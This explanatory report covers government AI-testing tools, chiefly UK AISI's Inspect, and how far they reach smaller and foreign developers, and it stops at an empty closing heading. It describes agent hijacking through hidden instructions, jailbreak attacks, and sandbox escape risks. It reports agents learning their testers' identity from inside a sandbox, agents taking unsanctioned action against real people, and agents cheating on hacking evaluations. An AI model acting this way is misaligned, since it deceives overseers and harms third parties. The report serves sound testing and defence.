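# Government AI safety tools, guidance and testing for developers outside the frontier laboratories

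## What do governments offer AI developers who lack a large safety team?

Since 2023, governments in Europe, North America and Asia have set up public bodies that test advanced AI models and develop methods for testing them. These bodies deal mostly with *frontier developers*, the few companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies employ their own safety researchers, whereas a software firm of thirty people may have good engineers but nobody who can recognise when a model gives a dangerous answer about a virus.

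The same public bodies also give away testing software, write guides on managing AI risk, run or arrange tests, and publish results. Much of this is free, and in principle a firm of thirty people can use it as easily as a frontier developer can. It is harder to establish how much of it reaches such firms and whether it makes anything safer.

### Models and tests

A *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training it on text and other data. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. An *agent* is a model with tools, such as a web browser or an email account, that let it carry out a task in several steps. A *safeguard* is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such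 as training it to refuse or putting a filter between it and the user.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some resemble school exams. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, included 30 high-school maths problems among the many tests it gave a Chinese model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The answers are all whole numbers below 1,000, so they are easy to mark. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as these problems, is called a *benchmark*.

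Other evaluations are much harder to build. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in which an agent must get through 32 steps to complete an attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. It puts the usage fees for one long run at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. A small firm could afford those fees, but it would struggle to pay for people who can design a realistic network and judge, when an agent stalls at step 11, whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

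### The other developers

A *non-frontier developer* is anyone outside the frontier group who trains, adapts or builds on a model. The term covers companies with very little in common.

ElevenLabs, which makes models that generate speech, is a smaller model maker. UK AISI announced a partnership with it in February 2026 on the security of voice AI. A fine-tuner trains an existing model further for a narrower job. For example, a security company might download an open-weight model and train it on its own records of past break-ins. An application developer builds a product on a model that another company trained. One example is SmartOSC, which builds AI systems for large businesses and recently joined Singapore's AI Verify Foundation.

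The developers outside the frontier laboratories also include Chinese open-weight companies such as Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in Beijing in 2019. In June 2026 it released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Z.ai is a large company, with 2025 revenue that CAISI put at $105 million and a July 2026 market value of $65 billion. Yet it published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, safeguards, or resistance to attackers who try to take over an agent. A government that wants to help non-frontier developers has to consider companies that could pay for tests but don't publish any, as well as those that can't afford them.

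The habits of developers without large safety teams matter more as the models they handle improve. UK AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI considered its evidence from simulated networks weaker because it came from few networks, and it did not claim that the gap would keep shrinking. But even a steady gap of half a year would let people run models on private servers with the capabilities frontier models had six months earlier.

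Most safeguards stop working on that private server. A company that sells access to a model can monitor for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model, but it loses all three abilities when it publishes the weights. Users can also remove the trained refusals, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) noted of GLM-5.2. Fine-tuners and application developers therefore make safety decisions that the original developer used to make, often without any dedicated safety staff. The supply of open-weight models is also growing. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, it observed that more and more Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier.

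### The public bodies

UK AISI is a research organisation inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models before and after release.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical guidance for industry. NIST divides its AI work chiefly between two units (NIST, 2026). The Information Technology Laboratory studies how to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models, including foreign ones. In autumn 2026 CAISI became CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes it as industry's main contact in the US government for testing, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological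 and chemical weapons. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November, put CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital and media industries, works through the AI Verify Foundation, an open-source community of companies that build, sell, test or use AI. Singapore also has an AI safety institute. China divides the work among several bodies. The Cyberspace Administration regulates public AI services, a national committee called TC260 writes the security standards, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs tests. China has also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization,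 which 29 countries agreed to establish in 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formed in 2024, brings together institutes from Britain, the United States, the European Union, France, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. China is not a member. The Network completed its first guide to good testing practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It wrote the guide more for third-party testers than for developers.

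### Four kinds of offering

Governments offer **software** that a developer can have within minutes. The best known is Inspect, which UK AISI released in 2024. OECD's *Inspect*, an entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's catalogue of AI tools, describes ready-made parts for writing an evaluation, a viewer for reading what the model did, and sealed-off environments where an agent can run untrusted code safely. UK AISI has since added dozens of ready-written evaluations and a library for experiments on keeping agents under control. Singapore's equivalent for language models is Project Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Such software saves weeks of engineering, but developers still have to decide what to test for.

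**Written guidance** is meant to fill that gap. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023, is a voluntary scheme for finding and handling risks across an organisation. A newer NIST series covers narrower topics. AI 800-2, issued in draft, covers automated evaluations, AI 800-3 covers the statistics behind them, and AI 800-4 covers the monitoring of systems after launch. Singapore's Starter Kit covers safety tests for applications that use language models. The guidance is free to download, but applying it takes a good deal of staff time, which is the scarcest resource at the firm of thirty.

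A **testing service** tests a developer's system for it, and this is where the gap between frontier developers and the rest is widest. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government testers examine their models before release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. A firm of thirty people does not get this kind of testing, but NIST also runs more open programmes. Its AI Consortium, a group of about 280 organisations that work on measurement, was accepting new members on a first-come, first-served basis when FedScoop published *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, although FedScoop also found hardly any public record of what the group had done. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation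 platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST announced in July 2026, grades models in selected areas on exclusive data. Singapore has gone furthest in serving application developers. Its Global AI Assurance Sandbox matches companies that deploy AI applications with specialist testing firms, and a separate programme accredits the testers.

**Published test results** require the least work from a developer, who only has to read them. CAISI's 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 compares the model with American and Chinese rivals. It may be the most useful thing any government has produced for an application developer choosing which model to build on. But CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and warned that Z.ai's online service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A fine-tuned copy could also differ, and no government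 will have tested it.

### Product reliability and severe risk

Application developers constantly meet failures of *product reliability*, such as a shop's chatbot promising a customer a refund that the shop does not offer. The shop loses money or a customer, finds the fault in its logs and corrects it. Developers have a commercial reason to test for such failures whether or not a government asks them to.

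*Severe risk* means large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, or a model that acts against its operators' intentions. In July 2026, the British and American centres, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), before Moonshot AI released the weights. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model completed all of "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a deliberately vulnerable network with no active defenders, in one of ten attempts. This does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run company, but an attacker with the weights can make as many attempts as they can pay for. The victims would mostly be people who never bought anything from Moonshot AI, so the company has less commercial reason to test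 for this kind of risk.

In *agent hijacking*, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and the AI agent that reads it follows them. This is an ordinary product defect for a firm selling an office assistant, but the same weakness could do serious damage in an agent with wide access.

Developers outside the frontier laboratories can find government help with reliability more easily than help with severe risk. Inspect can run tests for both, but not all the tests are public. CAISI has published its maths problems and a set of hacking puzzles, but it keeps private its benchmarks for dangerous biology questions, malicious hacking requests and agent hijacking. There are good reasons for this, since publishing dangerous questions would help people who want to cause harm and let developers train on the answers.

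### What has to happen before a model gets safer

An offering on a website changes nothing by itself. The developer has to know of it, use it, use it correctly, and then change something because of the result. These conditions multiply. If half the developers at each stage got through to the next, one in sixteen would reach the end. (The halves are invented; nobody has measured the real shares.)

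Raising awareness is the easiest step, and public bodies have had some success with it. One of NIST's online AI seminars in 2026 drew more than 1,700 registrations. But registering does not mean that a developer goes on to test a system, and there is less evidence that developers use the tools. At the end of 2025, UK AISI wrote that governments, companies and academics around the world were using its tools, but it did not break this down by company size. The OECD's catalogue entry for Inspect lists no use cases, though this is only weak evidence of low use because the catalogue relies on users to submit them.

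Developers without a safety team will have the most trouble using the tools correctly. When CAISI ran its maths benchmarks on GLM-5.2 without the answer format that Z.ai recommends, the scores were 5 to 10% lower. A similar mistake in a test for dangerous abilities would make a model look safer than it is. CAISI guarded against errors in its set-up by first reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores, a check that a small developer could copy.

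Choosing the wrong test can mislead a developer more than running the right one badly. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten jobs that involved building working attacks on known software flaws with no malicious purpose stated. A developer who had stopped after the 30 requests would have concluded that the safeguards worked. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the nonprofit SaferAI also saw no refusals on its own hacking and biology tasks.

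France's institute for AI evaluation, a member of the Network, advises evaluators with few resources to settle first which decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step. An application developer can respond to a test result by adding a filter or switching to another model, but a developer that publishes weights has to act before release, and even then the change may not last. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that removing hazardous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked well as a safeguard but might not survive fine-tuning.

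Z.ai provided an example of the fourth condition in August 2026. It judged its next model, GLM-5.3, so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is short, and users can strip many such controls from downloaded weights, but the delay was still a change made in response to a finding, in this case Z.ai's own. CAISI had published its criticism of GLM-5.2's safeguards the month before, but whether that influenced the decision is unknown.

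## How does the British testing software Inspect work?

Inspect is a free Python library for writing and running tests of AI models. UK AISI wrote it for its own work and released it in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone, including commercial firms, use and change it. The institute now develops it with Meridian Labs, whose founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform* quotes Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, as hoping that Inspect would be a building block for "AI safety institutes, research organisations and academia". Small companies, which he did not list, can also use it, but they need someone who can write simple Python and tolerate changes to the software, which AISI still labelled a beta version in *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026).

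### From question to log

A test in Inspect is called a *task* and has three parts. The *dataset* holds the questions, each with a target, which is either the right answer or a note on how to mark the answer. The *solver* produces an answer to each question, and the *scorer* marks it against the target.

AISI's guide to Inspect works through a small task on security advice. One question is how to store the passwords for a login system, and the target answer is a strong, salted hashing algorithm such as Argon2 or bcrypt. The solver adds an instruction to answer in a few words, as one security expert to another, then sends the question to the model. A correct reply might be worded very differently from the target, so the scorer has a model judge whether the two match. The task takes about twenty lines of code and runs with one typed command.

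Simpler scorers work when the answer has a fixed form. For a multiple-choice question, the scorer compares letters. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model has to find a secret string hidden on a computer, and the scorer looks for that string in the answer. These checks rarely go wrong. Model grading goes wrong more often, and Inspect adds to the risk by having the model under test mark its own answers by default. A fine-tuned model that no longer recognises a dangerous request may also fail to recognise its own dangerous reply. The developer can avoid this by naming another grader with one extra option in the command. In the guide's example, an OpenAI model answers the questions and a Google model marks them.

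The solver can also be an agent. For hacking puzzles, the guide uses a ready-made loop in which the model reasons about the problem, runs a command, reads the output and repeats until it submits an answer. The developer decides which tools the agent has, how many answers it may submit (three in the example) and when to stop it (after 30 messages in the example). Inspect can also cap time, cost or tokens, the units in which models read and write text, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. These settings affect the result. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the caps on an agent's computing changed its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve. If a developer sets a low cap to save money, the result may reflect the cap rather than the agent's ability.

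Inspect logs the questions, messages, commands, answers and scores from every run. The developer can read the log in a browser or load it into a table for analysis.

To run the same task on another model, the developer changes the model's name in the command. Inspect works with more than 20 providers and with models on the developer's own machines, which fine-tuners need. A firm can compare an original model with its own tuned copy on the same questions, or compare three companies' models before it picks one to build on. The comparison can still be unfair, because Inspect sends every model the same text and a format that suits one model can lower another's score, as CAISI found with GLM-5.2's maths results.

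### Sandboxes

An agent under test may try to run any command, so Inspect can confine its commands to a *sandbox*, a sealed-off environment that the developer discards afterwards. The sandbox is usually a Docker container, a compartment on an ordinary computer where programs run as if on a separate machine. The model and Inspect itself run outside the container. When the model issues a command to list the files in a folder, Inspect runs it in the container and returns the output. Each question gets its own container, so any damage an agent does during question 4 doesn't affect question 5.

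By default, the container has no network access. AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that if a developer writes their own configuration file, for example to give the agent a second machine to attack, it replaces Inspect's file, and Docker then lets the container reach the internet unless the new file forbids it. Forbidding it takes one line, but the developer has to know to add it. This block applies only to programs inside the container, so a web-search tool can still go online, as can any custom tool that runs outside the sandbox. AISI also warns that a capable model may gain administrator's rights inside its container, and that Inspect does not check whether anyone has installed Docker's security updates.

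AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes two alternatives to plain Docker. Kubernetes runs large numbers of containers and starts or stops them as demand changes. Proxmox provides complete virtual machines, which are harder to break out of, for high-risk tests. A written protocol helps the developer choose based on which tools the agent gets, how strongly to protect the host computer, and what the agent may reach over the network. Much of this suits organisations with infrastructure staff. AISI says in *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect* that it designed the Kubernetes version around its own systems and that other users may have to adapt it. A firm with no such systems can use Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes* to rent sandboxes from two cloud companies, Daytona and Modal, with little more than an account.

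In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent called OpenClaw, running in a sandbox on its research platform, had worked out the institute's name, the identity of a human operator and a timeline of some of the research, despite AISI's initial precautions. Later in the year AISI disclosed that agents in a routine hacking evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. If the institute that released these sandboxes can have such an incident, a small firm should think hard before it tests a hacking agent on an office computer. Plain question-and-answer tests give the model no tools, so they need no sandbox, and a firm can learn a good deal from them.

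### The ready-made tests

Developers can use ready-written tests from UK AISI's Inspect Evals collection instead of writing tasks from scratch. The collection launched in November 2024 and now has more than 200 entries. According to *inspect-evals 0.22.0*, most of them run with half a gigabyte of free memory, which any laptop has, though some that use Docker need up to 32 gigabytes.

A large part of the collection measures general ability. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, HellaSwag asks which continuation of an everyday scene makes sense, and MATH is a set of mathematics problems. An application developer can use such tests to choose a model, and a fine-tuner can use them to check whether the extra training has damaged the model's existing abilities. These tests concern product reliability and do not measure whether a model would, for example, help someone attack a hospital's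 network.

Other tests do relate to severe risk. Some test whether a model is able to help with serious harm. WMDP, for example, is a large set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Inspect's collection also includes capture-the-flag puzzles that Google DeepMind has used to test its models. Other tests check whether a model would agree to help. StrongREJECT sends forbidden requests to a chatbot, and AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks that take several steps.

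How a developer releases its model determines whether what the model can do matters more than what it declines to do. Refusals give some protection if a firm offers the model only through its own website, but users can remove them from published weights. A firm that publishes weights should therefore care more about what its model can do.

Even the tests for severe risks give only weak evidence of those risks. Answering a multiple-choice question about a virus is much easier than growing the virus. The Google DeepMind puzzles mentioned above come from picoCTF, a competition for school pupils, and a model could solve all of them and still fail at the 32 linked steps of "The Last Ones". A very low score is mildly reassuring if the developer has set the test up well, but a high score mainly means that the developer needs a harder test, and governments often keep harder tests private.

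### A worked test at a firm of five

Suppose a five-person firm has downloaded an open-weight model and trained it further on records of past computer break-ins, so that it can help customers investigate attacks. This training may also have made the model more willing to explain how to carry them out. The firm wants to know whether the model still refuses harmful requests, and has decided in advance to add a filter before launch if refusals have clearly fallen.

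The firm takes 200 harmful requests, some from a ready-made test and some of its own, and adds 100 harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to recognise a phishing email. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get full marks. Both the original model and the tuned copy answer every request five times, because a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. A commercial model from another company marks the answers. Every figure in the table is an assumption or is calculated from one.

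| Item | Assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 harmful, 100 harmless | 300 |
| Replies | 5 per request from each of 2 models | 3,000 |
| Tokens, tested models | 100 read and 400 written per reply | 1.5 million |
| Tokens, grader | 800 read and 100 written per reply | 2.7 million |
| Grader's fee | $1 per million tokens read, $5 per million written | $3.90 |
| Rented graphics processor for the tested models | 4 hours at $3 | $12 |
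| Staff | 21 hours at $80 | $1,680 |

Nearly all the money goes on 21 hours of staff time. The computing costs about $16. With a grader ten times as expensive it would cost about $51, which is still less than one hour of an employee's time. A model that writes out long reasoning before it answers might use ten times the tokens, but that would not add much to the total either. The firm spends five hours choosing the requests and deciding what counts as a refusal; six installing Inspect, getting both models to run and doing a short trial; six reading replies; and four correcting mistakes and deciding what to do. A firm that has done the test once could repeat it on its next model in perhaps half the time.

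The summary at the top of the log gives refusal rates for the harmful requests. Suppose the original model refused 970 of 1,000 requests and the tuned copy refused 870. (These results are invented, like the ones below.) The summary would show refusals falling from 97% to 87%. An employee then reads the tuned model's 130 apparent failures and finds that 30 are empty replies, because the model reached its length limit before producing any text. In another 20, the model refused and then offered harmless general advice, which the grader marked as compliance. That leaves 80 real failures. The same check reduces the original model's failures from 30 to 12, so the corrected refusal rates are 98.8% for the original and 92% for the tuned copy.

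The fall is smaller than it first looked, but the failures follow a pattern. Of the 80 real failures, 70 come from 14 requests that the tuned model answered on all five attempts, and all 14 present the attack as part of an investigation, which is how the firm's training records were worded. A general filter for rude or violent language would catch none of them. The firm can write more requests of that type to find out how far the problem extends, then add refusals in the same style to its training data and run the test again. The five repeats helped to show that the failures were consistent, but they can't replace more requests, because repeating a request only tests the model on that request.

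### Where the firm still needs skill

The employee who read the failures could also have missed replies that the grader wrongly passed. Some replies open with an apology and then give the instructions anyway, and an inaccurate grader counts these as refusals. The six hours of reading therefore have to include replies that the grader passed. In the example, an employee reads all 160 apparent failures and 100 of the apparent refusals, at about a minute each, and a colleague independently marks 100 of the same replies. If the two often disagree, the definition of a refusal is too vague for any grader to apply correctly.

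In its first published tests, UK AISI (2024) also had human graders mark a subset of the answers to see whether the automatic grader performed as they did. It has since published a statistical method for assessing such graders. A small firm can manage the simple comparison, which takes more patience than expertise, but whoever marks the answers needs some knowledge of the subject. An employee who cannot tell working attack code from nonsense will mark both as compliance. The firm of five probably has nobody who can judge answers to requests about viruses or nerve agents.

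Elicitation is harder because someone who wants a forbidden answer will respond to a refusal by rewording the request, splitting it into innocent-looking parts or looking up a known trick. In February 2026 AISI described Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack whose prompts get past even the best-defended systems. The 200 requests are plain ones, so the firm's 92% applies only to people who ask directly and do not persist. Inspect can run cleverer attacks, but someone has to supply them and know which are current.

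Poor elicitation makes tests of ability unreliable too. If an agent fails a hacking puzzle because its container lacks a common program, the failure doesn't measure its hacking ability. A specialist would notice the missing program, but a newcomer would be reassured by the score of zero.

### Reading transcripts with Inspect Scout

An employee can read 260 short replies in an afternoon, but a test of an agent may include hundreds of attempts, and a single attempt at a long task can fill many pages. UK AISI and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout to help analyse these transcripts. It runs *scanners* over them, small programs that each look for one thing. According to AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the supplied scanners include separate ones for refusals, signs that the model knew it was being tested, and attempts to use tools that were not available.

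Developers can also write other scanners. Some search for a pattern of words, and others put a question to a model. AISI gives a short code example of the second kind, which uses a model to check every transcript for a fault in the test environment that stopped the agent from finishing. That scanner would have found the missing program.

AISI recommends seven steps for analysing transcripts. The developer first decides what the analysis is for, organises the transcripts (removing personal data if necessary), and reads some of them by hand. The developer then narrows the question to something visible in the text, builds a scanner for it, and compares the scanner's findings with human judgements on a sample before using the results. That comparison matters most to a small team, because a scanner that relies on a model can be wrong in the same ways as an automatic grader, and a firm that skips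 the check has two unchecked models instead of one.

Developers need to read the transcripts of successful runs as well as failed ones. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* points out that an average pass rate can hide important differences in how an agent behaved. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so an agent that passes may only have found a way round the task.

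Scout may be the most useful of these tools for an application developer that never writes an Inspect test. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool also reads transcripts from other software, including LangSmith, which many developers use to record what their AI applications do. A firm could check its own assistant's reliability by scanning a month of conversations for wrong promises to customers, and it could scan the same records for hijacked agents.

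### The Engineering Playbook

Inspect runs easily on a laptop, but running it every week for thirty researchers, with dangerous agents and very large models, takes a lot of additional infrastructure. In June 2026 AISI published the Engineering Playbook, a guide to the infrastructure it uses. The playbook has five layers, which users can adopt separately, and links to open-source code where it exists. AISI calls it a snapshot of current practice and plans to keep updating it.

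*Evaluate* is the layer closest to Inspect. It adds AISI's methods for making tests repeatable and comparable between providers. *Isolate* covers the sandboxes and, more usefully, how to match their strength to the danger of the test. Inspect will start either a weak sandbox or a strong one, so developers need guidance on which to use.

*Connect* is a layer between the researchers and the companies whose models they call. Inspect can cap the cost of a test, but an organisation also needs to know who called which model and what all the tests cost together. Connect keeps those records and lets the organisation control the total. The firm of five can get most of the benefit from a spending limit on its account and a shared spreadsheet.

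*Run* is the platform a researcher works on. It consists of the machine, the data, the computing power, and a way to turn finished work into an application others can use. A small software company already has its own version of this and would gain little by copying AISI's, except perhaps if it wanted to sell testing to others.

*Scale* deals with hosting the largest open-weight models, which do not fit on one ordinary server. The main thing missing is the hardware, which a guide cannot supply, but British firms may be able to get some of it through a separate public programme. The University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* describes a rapid-access scheme that gives small and medium-sized firms up to 20,000 hours of processor time on national AI computers. That is enough to run eight processors for more than three months, while the refusal test above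 needed four hours on one.

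## Who uses Inspect, and are smaller and foreign developers among them?

Organisations that test other people's models use Inspect heavily, and so does at least one frontier developer. There is little evidence about other developers. One American company that fine-tunes open-weight models ran all its published tests in Inspect, and a Danish team cites the software in its paper on a small model. Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models, has built Inspect into its own testing tools, so some developers may be running Inspect without having chosen it. None of these examples is Chinese.

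Inspect's known adopters are roughly the audience UK AISI intended. *UK AI Safety Institute's Inspect Testing Platform* (Allaire, 2024) described the software as a way for researchers, safety organisations, governments and frontier model providers to work together. The OECD catalogue entry also lists start-ups as intended users, but the known adopters match Allaire's list better.

### Evaluators

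AISI named two outside users of Inspect when it released its Engineering Playbook in June 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes code to it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. AISI also mentioned other government institutions without naming them. One is certainly CAISI, the American centre, since it used an agent supplied with Inspect for its agent tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

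Apollo Research had already run tens of thousands of test questions on its own framework, and it expected switching to Inspect to take weeks of work and reduce its control over design. According to *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the Inspect team won Apollo over partly by answering complex questions within hours and often adding requested features by the next morning. AISI quotes Apollo as citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves", but Apollo was referring to features it expected Inspect to add, such as secure sandboxes. AISI's quotation omits that expectation, which makes the endorsement sound more like a judgment of the finished product than it was.

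Apollo's experience is good evidence that Inspect suits specialists, but weaker evidence that it suits a small software firm, which has no old framework to replace and probably can't count on having its requests met overnight. Apollo pointed out that its needs overlapped with AISI's.

Arcadia Impact maintains the Inspect Evals collection under contract to UK AISI. In September 2025 it asked donors for $50,000 to continue the work, and listed UK AISI, METR, the research institute RAND and CAISI as users. It had also asked users for feedback, and the detailed replies came from six people at UK AISI and two at CAISI. Fundraisers mention their most impressive users first, so Arcadia could have left out a few small companies. But anyone could have answered the request for feedback, and if many small companies were users, at least one would probably have replied in detail.

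The replies also show the problems a small firm can face when it uses the ready-made tests. Users told Arcadia Impact that they did not fully trust some of the tests and had to run their own checks. Some tests crashed, and others failed silently, for example because someone had set up a tool badly or the model had cheated without being caught. Changes in other software could also alter a test's behaviour unnoticed. AISI and CAISI have engineers who look for these faults, but a firm without such engineers may believe the score. Arcadia had asked AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff, but it paid for only 1.2. Donors then supplied the $50,000, but that covered only a few months, and the collection has since more than doubled.

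### Frontier developers

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a developer regularly using Inspect on its own models. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's testing tool, Petri, runs on Inspect. In Petri, one AI model plays out scenarios with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, which came out in autumn 2025. UK AISI now uses Petri too, to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

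Anthropic has handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that helps develop Inspect, partly so that others will regard the tool's results as neutral. Smaller developers can download Petri for free, but they do not have Anthropic's alignment researchers to decide which scenarios are worth running and whether a strange transcript is cause for alarm.

### Smaller developers

EdgeRunner AI, an American company that builds AI systems for the military, fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents. It wanted soldiers to be able to use the resulting model on a laptop with no network connection. The company ran every evaluation in Inspect (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025, *EdgeRunner 20B*). It wrote four military tests, covering infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge, and took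 six general tests from Inspect Evals to check whether the extra training had made the model worse at other tasks.

The company marked free-form answers with a model that another company had trained for marking, rather than with the model being tested. After more than 40 training runs, it used its results to identify which settings taught the model military facts without harming its reasoning. On the general tests, the tuned model did significantly worse than the original only in school-level maths at the lowest reasoning setting.

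Interpreting the results correctly was harder. EdgeRunner claimed that its model matched or beat GPT-5 on most of the military tests, but several of the matches came from tests too small to detect a difference. On the 142 cyber questions, at the medium reasoning setting, EdgeRunner's model made 39% more errors than GPT-5. With so few questions, a gap that large could easily arise by chance, so the company recorded a tie. But its model could still have been much worse than GPT-5, and no setting in Inspect would have corrected the company's interpretation.

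All ten tests measure knowledge or general ability, and none measures severe risk. The cyber questions cover subjects such as compliance, incident response and mission planning. So although EdgeRunner found Inspect, used it and changed its model because of the results, it did so only to make its product more reliable.

The evidence that a Danish project used Inspect is weaker. *Mimir* (Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that two universities and the company Ordbogen trained from scratch in just under three weeks on eight graphics processors. The paper cites Inspect, but this does not establish that the developers ran their tests on it. They used 20 benchmarks covering English, Danish, and maths and code, and also checked whether the model had memorised copyrighted text. With 1.78 billion parameters, Mimir is tiny by current standards, so its developers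 had less reason to test it for dangerous abilities than a company releasing a model like GLM-5.2.

University researchers also use Inspect for purposes far from AI safety, which shows that people outside governments and AI companies can manage the software. *BenchMarker* (2026) is a toolkit that uses Inspect to look for flaws in multiple-choice tests, such as questions a model can answer without understanding them. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) used Inspect to ask five models about threatened species.

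The species study also shows that Inspect's default settings can differ between models. The researchers kept the default limits on answer length, which were 131,072 tokens for Grok 3 but only 4,096 for the two models they ran on their own machines. The lower limit hardly matters for a short question about a species, but it could cut off a reasoning model before it completes its reasoning.

### Inspect inside Hugging Face

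Hugging Face may bring Inspect to more small developers than UK AISI reaches directly. Its free testing software, lighteval, offers several ways to run a test, and *lighteval 0.13.0* marks the one that uses Inspect as preferred. A developer types a single command with the name of a model and a benchmark, and lighteval runs the test through Inspect and saves a log that opens in Inspect's viewer. Some lighteval tests don't work this way yet, but Hugging Face is converting them.

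In February 2026 Hugging Face introduced Community Evals, which collects benchmark scores from the pages where developers publish their models and displays them on leaderboards. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), anyone who registers a benchmark must describe it in a file whose format comes from Inspect, so that other people can repeat the test. A developer in Bangalore or Hangzhou that publishes its scores on Hugging Face therefore takes part in a system built around British government software, perhaps without knowing it. However, a leaderboard score does not by itself show which software the developer ran.

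People mostly use this route to run ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, maths and coding. It also makes it easy to get a score without understanding it. Hugging Face's *Evaluate your model with Inspect-AI* includes an example in which a very small model scores 1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. Guessing would score about 25%. The most likely explanation is that the model failed to write its answers in a form the scorer could read, but a newcomer could easily take the score as a measure of how much science the model knew.

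### The other free test software

Developers who don't use Inspect may still test their models thoroughly with well-established competing tools. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, publishes the Language Model Evaluation Harness, and Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes OpenCompass, which includes many Chinese-language tests. Both tools are open source and run large collections of standard benchmarks.

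EleutherAI's harness can score a multiple-choice question without asking the model to write anything, by taking the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. This works even for a partly trained model that can't yet follow instructions, which would make it attractive to a company training a model from scratch. It also avoids the formatting failure that probably produced the 1% score. But many companies that sell access to a model don't reveal these probabilities, so an application developer often can't use the method. Inspect normally scores what the model writes or does, which is closer to what a customer or an attacker would see.

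A developer that already has a working set-up with either competitor would gain little by moving its maths and knowledge tests to Inspect. It would have more reason to switch when it starts to test agents, since Inspect was designed to work with tools and sandboxes. A Chinese developer would also have to consider whether it wants to depend on software from a foreign government's security institute. Inspect's open licence removes the practical danger, because the British government could not take away a version that a developer had already downloaded, but relying on it might still be politically awkward.

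### Why the usual counts do not settle it

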